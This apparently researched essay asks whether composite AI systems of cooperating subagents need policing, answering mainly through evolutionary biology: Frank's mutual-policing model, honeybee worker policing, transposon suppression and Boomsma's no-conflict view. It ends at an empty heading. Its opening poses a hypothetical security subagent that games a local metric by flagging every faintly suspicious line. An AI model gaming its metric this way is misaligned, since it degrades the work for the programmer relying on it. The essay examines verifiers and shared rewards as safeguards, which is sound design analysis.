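# Do AI systems built from cooperating subagents need policing? The evidence from multicellular life and from AI

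## Background: groups, selfish members and the two claims in dispute

A composite AI system is one whose output comes from several interacting subagents, each a model instance or module that does part of the task. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, creates the subagents and combines their results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives automated code review as an example. When a programmer submits a change, the orchestrator assigns one subagent to look for security flaws, another to check the tests, a third to assess the code's style and a fourth to assess its fit with the existing architecture. The orchestrator then combines their reports into a single review.

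Suppose the developers score each subagent only on its own part of the work, rather than on the whole system's result, and reinforce whatever scores well. Such a score is a local metric. If the security subagent's metric is the number of flaws it reports, it can raise its score by reporting every line that looks faintly suspicious. That makes the review worse, because the programmer has to pick out the real flaws from the false alarms. Must something in the system detect and block this behaviour, or can the designers set up the system so that a subagent gains nothing from it?

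Evolutionary biologists ask a similar question about genes, cells and insects, and disagree about the answer. Some AI researchers have begun to borrow from them. For example, *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) compares the evolution of bodies and colonies with AI agents composed of subagents.

### How a selfish variant spreads in a group it harms

Every animal is a group whose members descend from things that once reproduced on their own. A major evolutionary transition is the formation of a new kind of individual from such independent units. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) set two conditions for such a transition. The members can no longer replicate except as part of the group, and so little conflict remains among them that the group behaves as a single organism. Genes met these conditions when they joined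 into genomes, cells met them in animals and plants, and some insects have met them in colonies. Honeybee workers, for example, rear the queen's offspring and hardly ever have their own.

Genes, cells and worker bees are all subunits, members of a group that could in principle multiply on their own, and some still do. Transposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new positions in the genome. They harm their hosts, yet they make up around half of the human genome (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019, *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*). A cancer is a lineage of cells that keeps dividing at the body's expense. A honeybee worker cannot mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Biologists call such variants selfish, a word that refers only to their effect on reproduction and not to motives.

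Selfish variants spread because everyone in the group shares the benefit of a cooperative act, but only the cooperator bears the burden. A cheat, a member that takes the benefit without contributing, leaves more copies than its neighbours, even as the group does worse. This spread of some subunits at the expense of others in the same group is called within-group selection. Among-group selection is the spread of some groups at the expense of others, and it favours cooperators whenever groups with fewer cheats grow faster.

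Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, give a numerical case. Three groups of equal size contain producers, which make something useful to all, and cheats, which only use it. With 100 cells in each group at the start, the figures are these:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers at the start | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
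| Growth of the group | 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 3-fold |
| Cells at the end | 450 | 300 | 150 | 900 |
| Producers at the end | 70% | 45% | 20% | 53.3% |

The share of cheats rises by five percentage points in every group but falls from 50% to 46.7% across the whole population, because the group with the fewest cheats ends up with half of all the cells.

A formula gives the exact balance. Let *p* be the share of producers in a group, Δ*p* the change in that share, *w* the factor by which the group grows, and ⟨ ⟩ the plain average over groups. The change in the overall share of producers, Δ*P*, then satisfies

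⟨*w*⟩ Δ*P* = cov(*w*, *p*) + ⟨*w* Δ*p*⟩

The covariance term measures among-group selection and is positive when groups with more producers grow faster. The other term measures within-group selection, which is negative here. In the example, 3 × Δ*P* = 0.25 − 0.15, so Δ*P* is 0.033, the rise from 50% to 53.3%. Had the groups grown at more similar rates, the covariance would have been smaller and the cheats' overall share could have risen too.

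Chuang and colleagues then created this case in the laboratory with two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The producers release a molecule that switches on antibiotic resistance in both strains, while the cheats respond to the molecule without making it. Cheats grew faster in every mixed culture. Yet when the researchers pooled cultures that had started from different mixtures, the producers' overall share had risen by about ten percentage points on average. The result depends on timing, because cultures left to grow until they stop would reach similar sizes, and the producer-rich ones would lose their advantage. It also depends on how groups form. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly pooled the survivors and founded new groups from very few cells, so that by chance some groups contained hardly any cheats. Over several rounds, the producers rose from 10% of the population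 to more than 95%.

### Relatedness and the two kinds of transition

Founding a group from very few cells helps producers because it makes the members of each group alike and the groups different from one another. Biologists measure this likeness as relatedness, *r*: how much likelier than chance two subunits are to share the same heritable variant. Relatedness is 1 in a clone, 0 between random members of a population and, in most animals, 0.5 between full siblings. Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton put forward in the 1960s, uses it to state when selection favours a costly act of help:

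*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the reproduction the helper gives up and *b* is the reproduction the recipient gains. If the helper gives up one offspring and the recipient gains three, the act passes the test between full siblings (0.5 × 3 = 1.5) but fails between half-siblings (0.25 × 3 = 0.75). Within a clone, an act passes whenever the recipient gains more offspring than the helper gives up. No sacrifice passes between unrelated individuals, however large the benefit.

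A group can satisfy Hamilton's rule without becoming an organism. If the benefit is large enough, selection can favour help at quite low relatedness, even though each member would still do better by putting its own offspring ahead of its neighbours'. West and colleagues therefore argue that in a major transition, conflict between members has to shrink until it hardly matters, and a larger benefit cannot make up for low relatedness.

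*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) follows the biologist David Queller in dividing transitions into fraternal ones, which unite related subunits, and egalitarian ones, which unite unrelated subunits. Bodies and insect colonies are fraternal. The first complex cell was egalitarian. It formed when one microbe engulfed another, whose descendants are the mitochondria that now supply animal and plant cells with energy. Genomes are also egalitarian, because their genes are not copies of one another. Kinship cannot explain cooperation in an egalitarian group, so each partner must gain something directly, or something must stop it from cheating.

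### Policing and alignment by construction

Policing is action by a group or its members that detects or blocks selfish behaviour and so removes its benefit. Honeybee workers police one another by destroying eggs that other workers lay. Relatedness explains why selection favours this. Because male bees grow from unfertilised eggs, a worker has a relatedness of 0.5 to her own sons, 0.25 to the queen's sons and 0.375 to the sons of a full sister. But a honeybee queen mates with many males, so most of a worker's sisters are half-sisters, and her relatedness to their sons is only 0.125. A worker's genes therefore spread more if she lays eggs herself, and also if she removes her half-sisters' eggs and leaves the queen's alone. When every worker removes eggs, a worker no longer benefits from laying them. According to West and colleagues, policing in honeybees is so efficient that selection effectively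 favours workers that do not try to reproduce.

The alternative is alignment by construction, meaning any arrangement that gives subunits nothing to gain from selfishness in the first place. Clonal descent is the clearest example, because a cell that gives up reproducing loses nothing if its sister carries exactly the same genes. A bacterium that lives inside an insect can be in a similar position, even though it isn't related to its host. If it belongs to a clone and passes only from mother to offspring, it can multiply further only by helping its host reproduce.

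There is no sharp line between policing and alignment by construction. Ågren and colleagues use the broader term enforcement for any action that evolved at least partly to reduce selfish behaviour in a cooperative alliance. They say one result of enforcement is that mitochondria are inherited from only one parent, which keeps rival lineages from competing inside a cell. Once this pattern of inheritance exists, it works without anything having to detect cheats. Part of the dispute over how much cooperation is due to enforcement is about whether such cases count as enforcement.

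AI developers can police subagents, for instance with a verifier that checks each report before the orchestrator uses it. Or they can give all the subagents a shared reward, a single score for the whole system's result, so that no subagent scores better by making the result worse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) catalogues work on training teams of language models. The collection is hand-picked, and 51 of its entries have an identifiable type of reward. Of these, ten use a shared reward, four score each agent individually, and fifteen, the largest class, combine several kinds of score. The code-review case, which uses only local metrics, is therefore an extreme design.

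When subagents share a reward, one can contribute almost nothing and still receive the same credit as the rest. The developers then have to work out how much each subagent contributed, a problem called credit assignment. This differs from a clash of interests. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes failures of cooperation between agents with the same goal (miscoordination) from failures between agents with different goals (conflict), and it places credit assignment under miscoordination.

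Some developers avoid the difficulty by training only the orchestrator. In the technical report on its model, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot describes freezing the subagents, so that training does not change their parameters. The team chose this partly because a correct final answer does not show that every subagent did its part well. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the orchestrator. A frozen subagent cannot learn during such training to exploit any metric, local or shared. It resembles a cell or a worker bee only if the developers copy, keep or discard it individually through some other process.

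### The two claims

The suppression claim is that groups become stable wholes only when something suppresses selfish behaviour among their subunits. Ågren and colleagues reviewed cooperation at every scale from genomes to partnerships between species and found enforcement throughout. Their mathematical models predict that enforcement will evolve under a wide range of conditions. Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, makes a narrower claim, that where relatedness is low, cooperation can often last only if something represses competition among the members. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, adds that larger cooperative systems need more sophisticated and resource-intensive means of suppressing cheats.

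Ågren and colleagues, leading advocates of the suppression claim, argue that when harmful selfishness appears, enforcement can evolve to restore cooperation at any level of life, whereas kinship helps only among kin. They do not defend the claim as a universal law, which would be too strong. They grant that enforcement is not always the most important mechanism, that relatedness accounts for much of the cooperation in families and clones, and that some potential conflicts are never expressed.

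The self-organisation claim is that a whole with differentiated parts can arise without elaborate control. The evidence for it in this report is a computer model by Furusawa and Kaneko, described in *Origin of complexity in multicellular organisms*. As the simulated cells divide and exchange chemicals, they settle into distinct types "without any elaborate control mechanism".

The two claims concern different problems, so they need not conflict, even though one suggests that the designer of a composite AI system should build in policing and the other suggests leaving the parts to organise themselves. The suppression claim concerns conflict, where one member can gain at the others' expense. Furusawa and Kaneko explain how members that start out alike come to differ. They call some of their cells "selfish", but they mean cells that multiply fast alone and slowly in a crowd of their own kind,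 not cheats that invade a group of cooperators.

Both claims could therefore be true. Specialisation and conflict occur together in *Dictyostelium* slime moulds, where separate cells gather into a single body and some die to form a stalk that lifts the others. West and colleagues judge that enough conflict remains among these cells for selection to favour cheats. A small clonal clump of identical cells has neither specialists nor cheats. How parts come to differ is a separate question from how their interests come to align, and a group whose interests do not align still needs a way to detect and suppress violations. In the code-review system, four copies of one model might fall into useful roles without instruction, but a badly chosen local metric could still reward one of them for spoiling the review.

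Biologists and modellers hold three positions. The policing view, which draws on Steven Frank's model of mutual policing, is that when members could gain by cheating, their cooperation lasts only if something removes that gain. The no-conflict view, whose most developed form Bourke attributes to Jacobus Boomsma, is that multicellular life began in clonal groups that had no conflict to suppress, so policing could not have contributed to its origin. The self-organisation view is that specialised parts emerge from interactions among the members, without an elaborate mechanism to assign their roles.

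## The view that cooperation depends on policing

The policing view grew out of the question of why meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, is usually fair. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass only one to each offspring. Meiosis normally gives both copies an equal chance of being passed on. But some genes bias meiosis in their own favour, which biologists call meiotic drive, and such a gene can spread even while it harms the organism.

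In the 1970s the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed that selection favours genes that suppress a driving gene elsewhere in the genome. A driving gene gets into most of the eggs or sperm and often carries harmful mutations with it, so the other genes leave fewer copies. Leigh compared the genome to a "parliament of genes", in which the majority stops a few members from profiting at everyone else's expense. Once suppression makes meiosis fair, a gene can leave more copies only if the whole organism has more offspring.

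Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, traces how other biologists took up the idea. Richard Alexander applied it to human societies, arguing that rules such as monogamy even out men's chances of having children, which reduces rivalry within a group and strengthens it against its neighbours. Leo Buss applied it to the cells of animal bodies. John Maynard Smith disagreed with Buss about cells, but in 1988 he stated the general principle in its strongest form, that whenever a new kind of individual arose, something had to suppress the disruptive effects of selection at the level below. Frank ranks the repression of competition as the second major force in the evolution of cooperation, alongside kin selection, which Hamilton's rule describes.

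On this view, if the members of a group cannot compete with one another, each can do better only by making the group do better. Kinship has a similar effect, but not in an egalitarian group such as the first complex cell.

### Frank's model of mutual policing

Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, expressed this reasoning mathematically, starting with the origin of cells. Small replicating molecules had to pool their efforts before they could copy genetic material accurately, but a parasite that used the pooled benefits without contributing should have outcompeted the rest. Frank concluded that self-restraint among relatives could not have solved this problem alone, and that "mutual policing and enforcement of reproductive fairness are required" for social complexity to increase.

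Each individual in the model has two heritable traits. Its competitiveness, *z*, is the effort it puts into taking a larger share of the group's resources. Its policing, *a*, is the effort it puts into stopping others from doing so. Its fitness, *w*, is

*w* = (*ā* − *ca* + (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *ā*)) × (1 − *z̄*(1 − *ā*))

where *c* is the cost of policing and a bar marks the average for the group. The left-hand bracket is the individual's share. The group divides a fraction *ā* of its resources equally, and the members compete for the rest, so that an individual twice as competitive as the average gets twice the average portion of it. The policer's own costs, *ca*, come off the share. The right-hand bracket is the success of the group as a whole, which falls with whatever competitiveness the policing fails to suppress.

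Suppose first that nobody polices. Then *a* and *ā* are both zero, and the formula shrinks to

*w* = (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*)

An individual slightly more competitive than its neighbours gains a larger share, at a rate of (1 − *z*)/*z* for each unit of extra competitiveness. But its relatives tend to carry the same variant, so the group's average rises too, by *r* for each unit. A higher average lowers fitness at a rate of 1/*z*, because it both shrinks the individual's portion and damages the group. Selection stops changing competitiveness when the gain equals the loss:

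(1 − *z*)/*z* = *r*/*z*, which gives *z*\* = 1 − *r*

The group's success is then 1 − *z*\*, which equals *r*. Clones have an *r* of 1 and restrain themselves completely. A group with a relatedness of 0.25 loses three quarters of what it could have produced. Frank measures an individual's relatedness to the whole group, including itself, so even a group of *n* unrelated individuals has an *r* of 1/*n*.

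Now let a rare variant police a little. The cost comes off a share of the group's output, which is only *r*, so each unit of policing costs the individual *cr*. Each unit also raises the group's average policing by *r*, and every unit of average policing restores 1 − *r* of the group's success. Policing spreads if the gain is larger than the cost:

*r*(1 − *r*) > *cr*, which gives *r* < 1 − *c*

The same calculation at higher levels of policing gives the same condition, provided competitiveness has had time to adjust. Policing that spreads at all therefore keeps spreading until it is complete. At that point competing gains nobody anything, and every member's fitness is 1 − *c*. With a policing cost of 0.1, the results are these:

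| Relatedness to the group | Success without policing | Success with full policing | Does policing spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ten strangers) | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | No |
| 1 (a clone) | 1 | 0.9 | No |

At a relatedness of 0.95, policing would take a tenth of members' fitness and recover only a twentieth. In a clone there is nothing to police. Low relatedness favours policing because it makes the group so unproductive that improving it is worth a large loss of fitness. Frank's claim that self-restraint is insufficient therefore holds, even in his own model, only when relatedness is below 1 − *c*, where *c* is the fraction of fitness that members give up to policing.

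In this model, policing makes the members more competitive, because it blocks most of the damage that competition does to the group and so weakens selection for self-restraint. At a relatedness of 0.25 and a cost of 0.1, competitiveness rises from 0.75 without policing to about 3.3 under full policing. If policing suddenly failed, the group would do far worse than one that had never had any. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but bursts the fish at the surface.

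In his 2003 version, Frank adds a term, *d*, for the harm an individual suffers from competing, whether or not it succeeds. Strong policing then makes competing wasteful, so competitiveness can decline. As *d* rises, both competitiveness and investment in policing fall. Whether the members of a policed group restrain themselves or keep competing without success therefore depends on how much a failed attempt harms them.

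### How readily policing evolves

Later modellers kept Frank's central result but found that policing may be slower to evolve, or harder to start, than his equation suggests. In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) replaced his smoothly varying traits with explicit genes in families of full and half siblings. As in his model, policing could begin only if the fitness lost by policing was below a half among full siblings and below three quarters among half-siblings. But they also found many stable mixtures of individuals who police and "civilians", who benefit from the reduced competition but do not police. A mutation can move the population from one mixture to another, but the move may be away from Frank's optimum. Reaching that optimum requires mutations in both traits, of suitable sizes and in the right order. Brandvain and Wade estimate that this takes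 on the order of 1/μ² generations, where μ is the mutation rate. If a suitable mutation arises once in 100,000 generations, that is about ten billion generations, and they doubt that many species last that long.

Brandvain and Wade also correct a common reading of Frank's result, that policing is an alternative to kin selection because low relatedness favours it. With competitiveness held fixed, policing spreads from zero when *c* < *rz*/(1 − *z*), where *c* is the fitness a policer loses, *r* is relatedness and *z* is competitiveness. This condition is easier to meet when relatedness is high. At a competitiveness of 0.5, the loss must be below 0.5 for full siblings and below 0.25 for half-siblings. When competitiveness evolves as well, low relatedness favours policing, because less related groups compete harder and so have more to gain from it. In these models, policing that lowers the policer's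 fitness still spreads only if benefits to relatives, or the policer's own share of the group's improvement, make up for the loss. Brandvain and Wade conclude that policing and altruism hold groups together in different ways but evolve by the same process.

El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, questioned the assumptions. In the derivation above, the policer's cost is *cr* rather than *c*, so it nearly disappears in just those groups that selfishness has almost ruined. When they dropped this assumption, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. A simple variant of Frank's equation shows why. If the policer bears the full cost *c* whatever the state of the group, the condition for policing to spread becomes *r*(1 − *r*) > *c*. With a cost of 0.1, policing then spreads only when relatedness is between about 0.11 and 0.89, so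 it would no longer evolve among the ten strangers in the table, whose *r* is 0.1. With a cost above 0.25, it never spreads.

Another assumption is that policing restores everything that selfishness destroyed. Without this assumption, full policing did not evolve. El Mouden and colleagues also found that large group size and competition between relatives work against policing, and that policing is easier to maintain than to start. For the suppression claim, this last result means that policing in a long-established group is weak evidence that policing helped to found the group.

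Other extensions make policing easier. Frank (1996) let individuals differ in strength or resources. A given amount of policing takes a smaller fraction of a strong individual's fitness, and quite small differences are enough for the strong to take over most of the work while the weak stop policing altogether. In the 2003 paper, Frank also modelled ostracism. Individuals behave selfishly or cooperatively in one period, cooperators may pay to expel selfish members, and whoever remains interacts again. Expelling begins to spread if

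*c* < *K*(*d* − *r*)/(1 − *d*)

where *d* is now the cost of cooperating and *K* is the weight of the later period relative to the earlier one. If both periods count equally and cooperation costs 0.5, ten strangers can evolve ostracism at any cost below 0.8, whereas a group with a relatedness of 0.4 can do so only below 0.2. An individual who cooperates but leaves the expelling to others still does better than its more dutiful neighbours. The policers' compensation is a more cooperative group in the later period, so a group that is about to dissolve has no reason to expel anyone.

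Direct tests of these models are rare. Kümmerli compared the 26 cantons of Switzerland and found that those with larger populations and more foreign residents spent more per head on police. The theory predicts this if these figures indicate low relatedness. But cities have many other reasons to spend more on police, so the biological cases are better evidence.

### Selfish genes and organelles

In their 2019 review, Ågren and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that Frank's assumptions made policing too likely. They therefore built a separate model for each of several biological systems, including early replicating molecules, simple cells that fuse, and small multicellular bodies. Without enforcement, selfish variants spread in every model. Enforcement could also evolve in every model, though it was rarer or less effective when it greatly reduced the enforcer's fitness.

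In their model of early replicators, molecules that shared a cell also shared its fate. Biologists often take this to be enough for cooperation, but it produced little directly, because a molecule still gained by copying itself at the others' expense. But the shared fate made the cell worth protecting, so enforcement evolved and high levels of cooperation followed. A common interest and enforcement can therefore work together, because the common interest gives enforcement a reason to evolve.

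The best evidence at this level comes from transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves. Geneticists first detected the P element, a transposon in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, in the 1970s because it causes defects in the offspring of certain crosses. In under 40 years, American populations of the fly evolved the ability to silence it with small RNA molecules. The P element has since entered a related species, *D. simulans*, where it causes deformities and sterility, and several strains of that species can already silence it. The plant *Arabis alpina*, by contrast, seems to have lost effective control of one class of transposon, and it now has more transposon-derived DNA than some related species have in their entire genomes.

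These examples are useful because they show selection as it happens. A selfish element arrives and does damage, and suppression follows within decades. The same process could obstruct gene drives, the artificial selfish elements that genetic engineers are designing to spread useful traits through wild populations, such as a reduced ability of mosquitoes to carry malaria. One of the engineers' main concerns is how easily suppressor genes arise and stop the drive.

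The evidence from organelles, such as mitochondria and chloroplasts, is harder to interpret. Under uniparental inheritance, only one parent's organelles survive when two cells fuse, so rival lineages do not mix. A model by Ågren and colleagues supports their view that uniparental inheritance evolved as enforcement.

As Rolf Hoekstra pointed out in 1987 and Frank discusses, preventing mixing does not immediately give a cell better mitochondria. Mitochondria evolve restraint over many generations, so selection will favour the cell that first prevents mixing only if it gains some more immediate benefit. Frank lists two possible benefits. A cell that excludes the other parent's organelles may also exclude parasites, and some symbionts may compete less as soon as they meet only their own kind.

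Comparing species cannot settle the matter, because all living species whose fusing cells are of equal size appear to have uniparental inheritance already. Ågren and colleagues offer indirect evidence from the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. Of its two mating types, minus passes on the mitochondria and plus passes on the chloroplasts, and the cell eliminates the unwanted mitochondria and chloroplasts at different times and by different means. This may indicate that two separate conflicts arose and that each was suppressed in its own way. This evidence is much weaker than the observation of flies silencing a transposon.

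Uniparental inheritance also creates a new conflict. Mitochondria pass through females only, so a mitochondrial gene can make a plant's pollen sterile without reducing its own transmission. Many plants have evolved genes in the cell nucleus that restore the pollen. Because of these genes, biologists rarely find plants with sterile pollen in natural populations of the monkey flower *Mimulus guttatus*. When they crossed it with a related species, *M. nasutus*, the sterility reappeared. A group can therefore look free of conflict because it suppresses conflict well. Ågren and colleagues infer from this that biologists have underestimated enforcement. But a group may equally look free of conflict because none ever arose, and only an experiment that removes the suppression, as the crosses do, can distinguish the two explanations.

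Partnerships between species are the clearest evidence that enforcement can work without a shared line of descent. The bobtail squid houses light-producing bacteria, *Vibrio fischeri*, which help it hunt and hide. Each generation of squid picks up its bacteria from the sea, so neither kinship nor joint inheritance aligns the interests of host and bacteria. Yet nearly all of the bacteria cooperate. The squid selects them in several ways, including with enzymes that harm strains that produce no light. Fig trees abort fruits in which wasps have laid eggs without pollinating the flowers, and wasps pollinate most often in the fig species that abort such fruits most readily.

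### Worker policing in honeybees

The honeybee is the standard and best-measured example of policing. Relatedness favours policing when a queen has mated with more than two males. Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, chose the species for their experiments because its queens mate with 10 to 20 males.

The experimenters gave colonies male eggs laid by queens and by workers, and the colonies' workers removed more than 99% of the worker-laid eggs. In this and similar experiments, researchers used forceps to move the eggs into test cells, mostly in colonies unrelated to the bees that had laid them. Workers killed about 98% of the worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen-laid ones, an error rate that would make policing very wasteful.

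Most of that loss came from people handling the eggs. *Worker policing in the honeybee* did not establish how often workers destroy queen-laid eggs that nobody has touched, but *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, a later study of the same species, measured this. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers mistakenly removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers. Within three days, the queen refilled 85% of the emptied male cells and 61% of the emptied worker cells, so only about 1.5% of cells of either kind were still empty because of a mistake.

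Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured how often workers try to reproduce. He used four colonies whose queens carried an uncommon form of an enzyme. A newly laid egg contains only its mother's form of the enzyme, so he could recognise many of the workers' eggs. Eight of the 413 male eggs he collected within two hours of laying could not have been the queen's, compared with four of the 1,549 he collected after a night in the hive.

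To estimate how many eggs workers lay, Visscher measured how fast their eggs disappear. He placed 92 worker-laid eggs in two of the colonies and counted the survivors every 15 minutes. The colonies removed about 2.6% of the remaining eggs each minute, so half were gone in 27 minutes. After correcting for these losses, and for workers whose eggs looked like the queen's, he estimated that workers lay about 7% of a colony's male eggs, though the data are consistent with anything from 4% to 14%. Yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Visscher estimated that around 0.01% of workers lay eggs, or three or four bees in a colony of 30,000 to 40,000.

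Policing here is a continuing activity, and the threat of it does not stop every worker from laying eggs. Very few workers do lay, however, so policing does not have to catch many offenders. In a comparison of bee, ant and wasp species that Ågren and colleagues cite, fewer workers have active ovaries where colonies remove workers' eggs more effectively, which supports a deterrent effect.

Frank nonetheless cautions against treating the honeybee as a test of his main model. Egg removal transfers reproduction from workers to the queen. It makes the colony more productive only if workers respond by putting less effort into eggs and more into useful tasks, and in 2003 he knew of no direct evidence that they do. Selection could favour policing because of relatedness even if the colony gained nothing.

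Relatedness cannot be the whole explanation either. In the Cape honeybee of South Africa, *Apis mellifera capensis*, workers can lay female eggs without mating. A worker is equally related to these eggs and to the queen's daughters, so she should gain nothing in relatedness by removing them. Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks found that Cape colonies remove worker-laid eggs anyway. The bees may be removing defective eggs as well as suppressing rivals, since two of four studies that compared how well the two kinds of egg hatch found that workers' eggs do worse.

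Some Cape workers evade policing altogether. In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape bees into northern South Africa, the range of another subspecies, *A. m. scutellata*. *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (Martin, Beekman, Wossler and colleagues, 2002) reports that Cape workers parasitised the local colonies and laid eggs that the host workers failed to remove. Managed colonies died over a wide area. This is among the most direct evidence for the policing view, because the host colonies were otherwise intact and collapsed when their workers failed to stop a selfish lineage from reproducing.

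Repeated exposure can also weaken detection. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* describes an experiment on ants in groups without a queen. At the start, only 4% of the worker-laid eggs that experimenters gave them survived for a day. After the ants had regularly received such eggs for nine weeks, 76.7% survived, compared with 24% in groups that had received a queen's eggs instead. The ants had partly learned which eggs to tolerate from the eggs they encountered.

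Honeybees avoid some conflicts without policing individual offenders. A female larva could in principle gain by becoming a queen, but workers raise queens only in special cells and control how much each larva eats. In some stingless bees, larvae determine their own caste. Ågren and colleagues report that about a fifth of the females in these species emerge as queens, and that workers then kill them. This keeps the number of queens down, but the colony loses bees it has already raised.

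### What counts as enforcement

For Ågren and colleagues, the executions and the special cells are both enforcement. Their formal definition begins with the selfishness that an individual experiences from its partners, which they write as

*y* = Σ *β*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is how selfishly partner *i* behaves, and *β*ᵢ is how strongly the individual interacts with that partner. An action enforces cooperation if it reduces *y* and evolved at least partly for that reason. It can reduce *y* by changing how partners behave, as when a cell silences a transposon, or by making the individual interact more with better partners, as when a bumblebee abandons a plant that offers too little nectar.

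In *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020) accept that enforcement is central to cooperation but object to using the word so broadly. They argue that in everyday language, enforcement means manipulating another by force and benefiting at their expense. They also consider it essential to separate manipulation that harms a partner from manipulation that helps or rewards them.

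In their published reply, Ågren, Davies and Foster say that their usage is established in the field and that they have defined it mathematically. They point out that the everyday definition would also cover a lion killing a zebra. They illustrate harm and help with an animal that controls the microbes in its gut. It can poison the uncooperative strains or feed the cooperative ones, and either way the cooperative strains become relatively more common.

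The reply is convincing about the microbes, where the two methods have the same effect on which strains spread. It does not remove the difficulty that a broad definition creates for the claim that groups need enforcement. The more mechanisms a term covers, the easier it is to find one of them in any stable group. The definitions sort some familiar cases as follows:

| Mechanism | Manipulation by force (Engelhardt and Taborsky) | Policing: detects or blocks selfish behaviour | Enforcement (Ågren and colleagues) |
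|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee workers eat other workers' eggs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small RNAs silence a transposon | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| A bumblebee abandons a plant with little nectar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cells keep one parent's mitochondria | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Bacteria in a clonal patch share what they secrete | No | No | No |

If policing means force, cooperation often works without it, as in the bumblebee and the plant. If it means detecting or blocking selfish behaviour, there is good evidence that groups need it where members can still gain by cheating, as transposons and honeybee workers can, but poor evidence elsewhere. If it means enforcement in the broadest sense, almost every cooperative group has some, even clonal ones such as animal bodies, which have many defences against cancer. But a definition that broad is little help in deciding whether a new group needs anything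 that watches its members.

The broad definition is also narrow in one respect, because it depends on why a behaviour evolved. Some workers may eat others' eggs to make room for their own. Ågren and colleagues do not count this as enforcement in the strict sense, although it has the same effect on the colony. So two groups with identical behaviour could differ in whether they rely on enforcement.

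The definition affects what a developer of composite AI systems can learn from the biology. Suppose she replaces the subagents' local metrics with a shared reward, so that none of them gains by spoiling the result. By analogy with uniparental inheritance, she has enforced cooperation in the sense that Ågren and colleagues intend, but she has not policed the subagents. She can agree with them entirely without adding a verifier or any sanctions among the agents. The honeybee evidence would give her a reason to add policing only if some subagent could still gain at the others' expense.

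## The view that multicellular life began with no conflict to police

In *Domains and Major Transitions of Social Evolution* (2022), the evolutionary biologist Jacobus Boomsma argues that bodies and insect colonies evolved from groups whose members initially had nothing to gain at one another's expense. Bourke summarises and criticises the book. If Boomsma is right, honeybee policing helps to explain how an established colony runs but not how colonies began.

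### Closed groups and lifelong pairs

Boomsma's argument depends on a distinction between closed and open groups. A closed group takes in no new genes after its founders form it. An animal's body is closed, because all its cells descend from one fertilised egg. So is an insect colony whose queen mates with a single male, never mates again and produces all the other members. In an open group, such as a colony of naked mole-rats, members can mate with outsiders. Boomsma calls open groups societies, and he argues that no major transition has begun in one.

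In his account, the founders' lifelong commitment to each other closes a group. In *Tamed Conflict* (2019), a profile from the Wissenschaftskolleg, an institute for advanced study in Berlin, he points out that an egg and a sperm usually have no common interest before they fuse. Afterwards they either develop together or both die. A queen and her mate are in a similar position, because neither will ever have another partner.

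This commitment changes what a helper stands to gain. A young insect can stay and raise siblings, or leave and raise offspring of its own. Hamilton's rule then takes the form

*sb* > *oc*

where *b* is the number of extra siblings it raises by staying, *c* is the number of offspring it gives up, and *s* and *o* are its relatedness to siblings and to offspring. In a colony of full siblings, *s* and *o* are both 0.5. In a clone they are both 1. Either way they cancel out, and helping pays whenever *b* is larger than *c*. An insect that gives up ten offspring need raise only eleven siblings. If its mother had mated with many males, *s* would be close to 0.25 and it would have to raise more than twenty.

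Boomsma argues that a transition within a species requires equal relatedness. The transition then happens if helping remains more productive than breeding for many generations. Selection favours members that help unconditionally, until a whole class of them can do nothing else. Boomsma places the origin of the new individual at this point, when cells become permanent body cells or larvae develop into permanent workers. Multiple mating and worker policing came later, so he treats them as elaborations. He also argues that later conflicts affect how an organism allocates its resources, such as between male and female functions, but not how it acquires them.

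Boomsma supposes that groups were already closed for other reasons before any transition began. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* (2020), a comparison of 139 species, gives this some support. In its data, all the multicellular lineages that originated in water form groups from daughter cells that stay attached after division, while two thirds of those that originated on land form groups from separate cells that gather. Habitat, rather than any threat from cheats, may therefore explain why some early groups were clonal. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* (2023) adds that clonal groups differ from one another in heritable ways as soon as they form, so selection among groups can start before they have evolved any means of controlling their members.

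### What living species show

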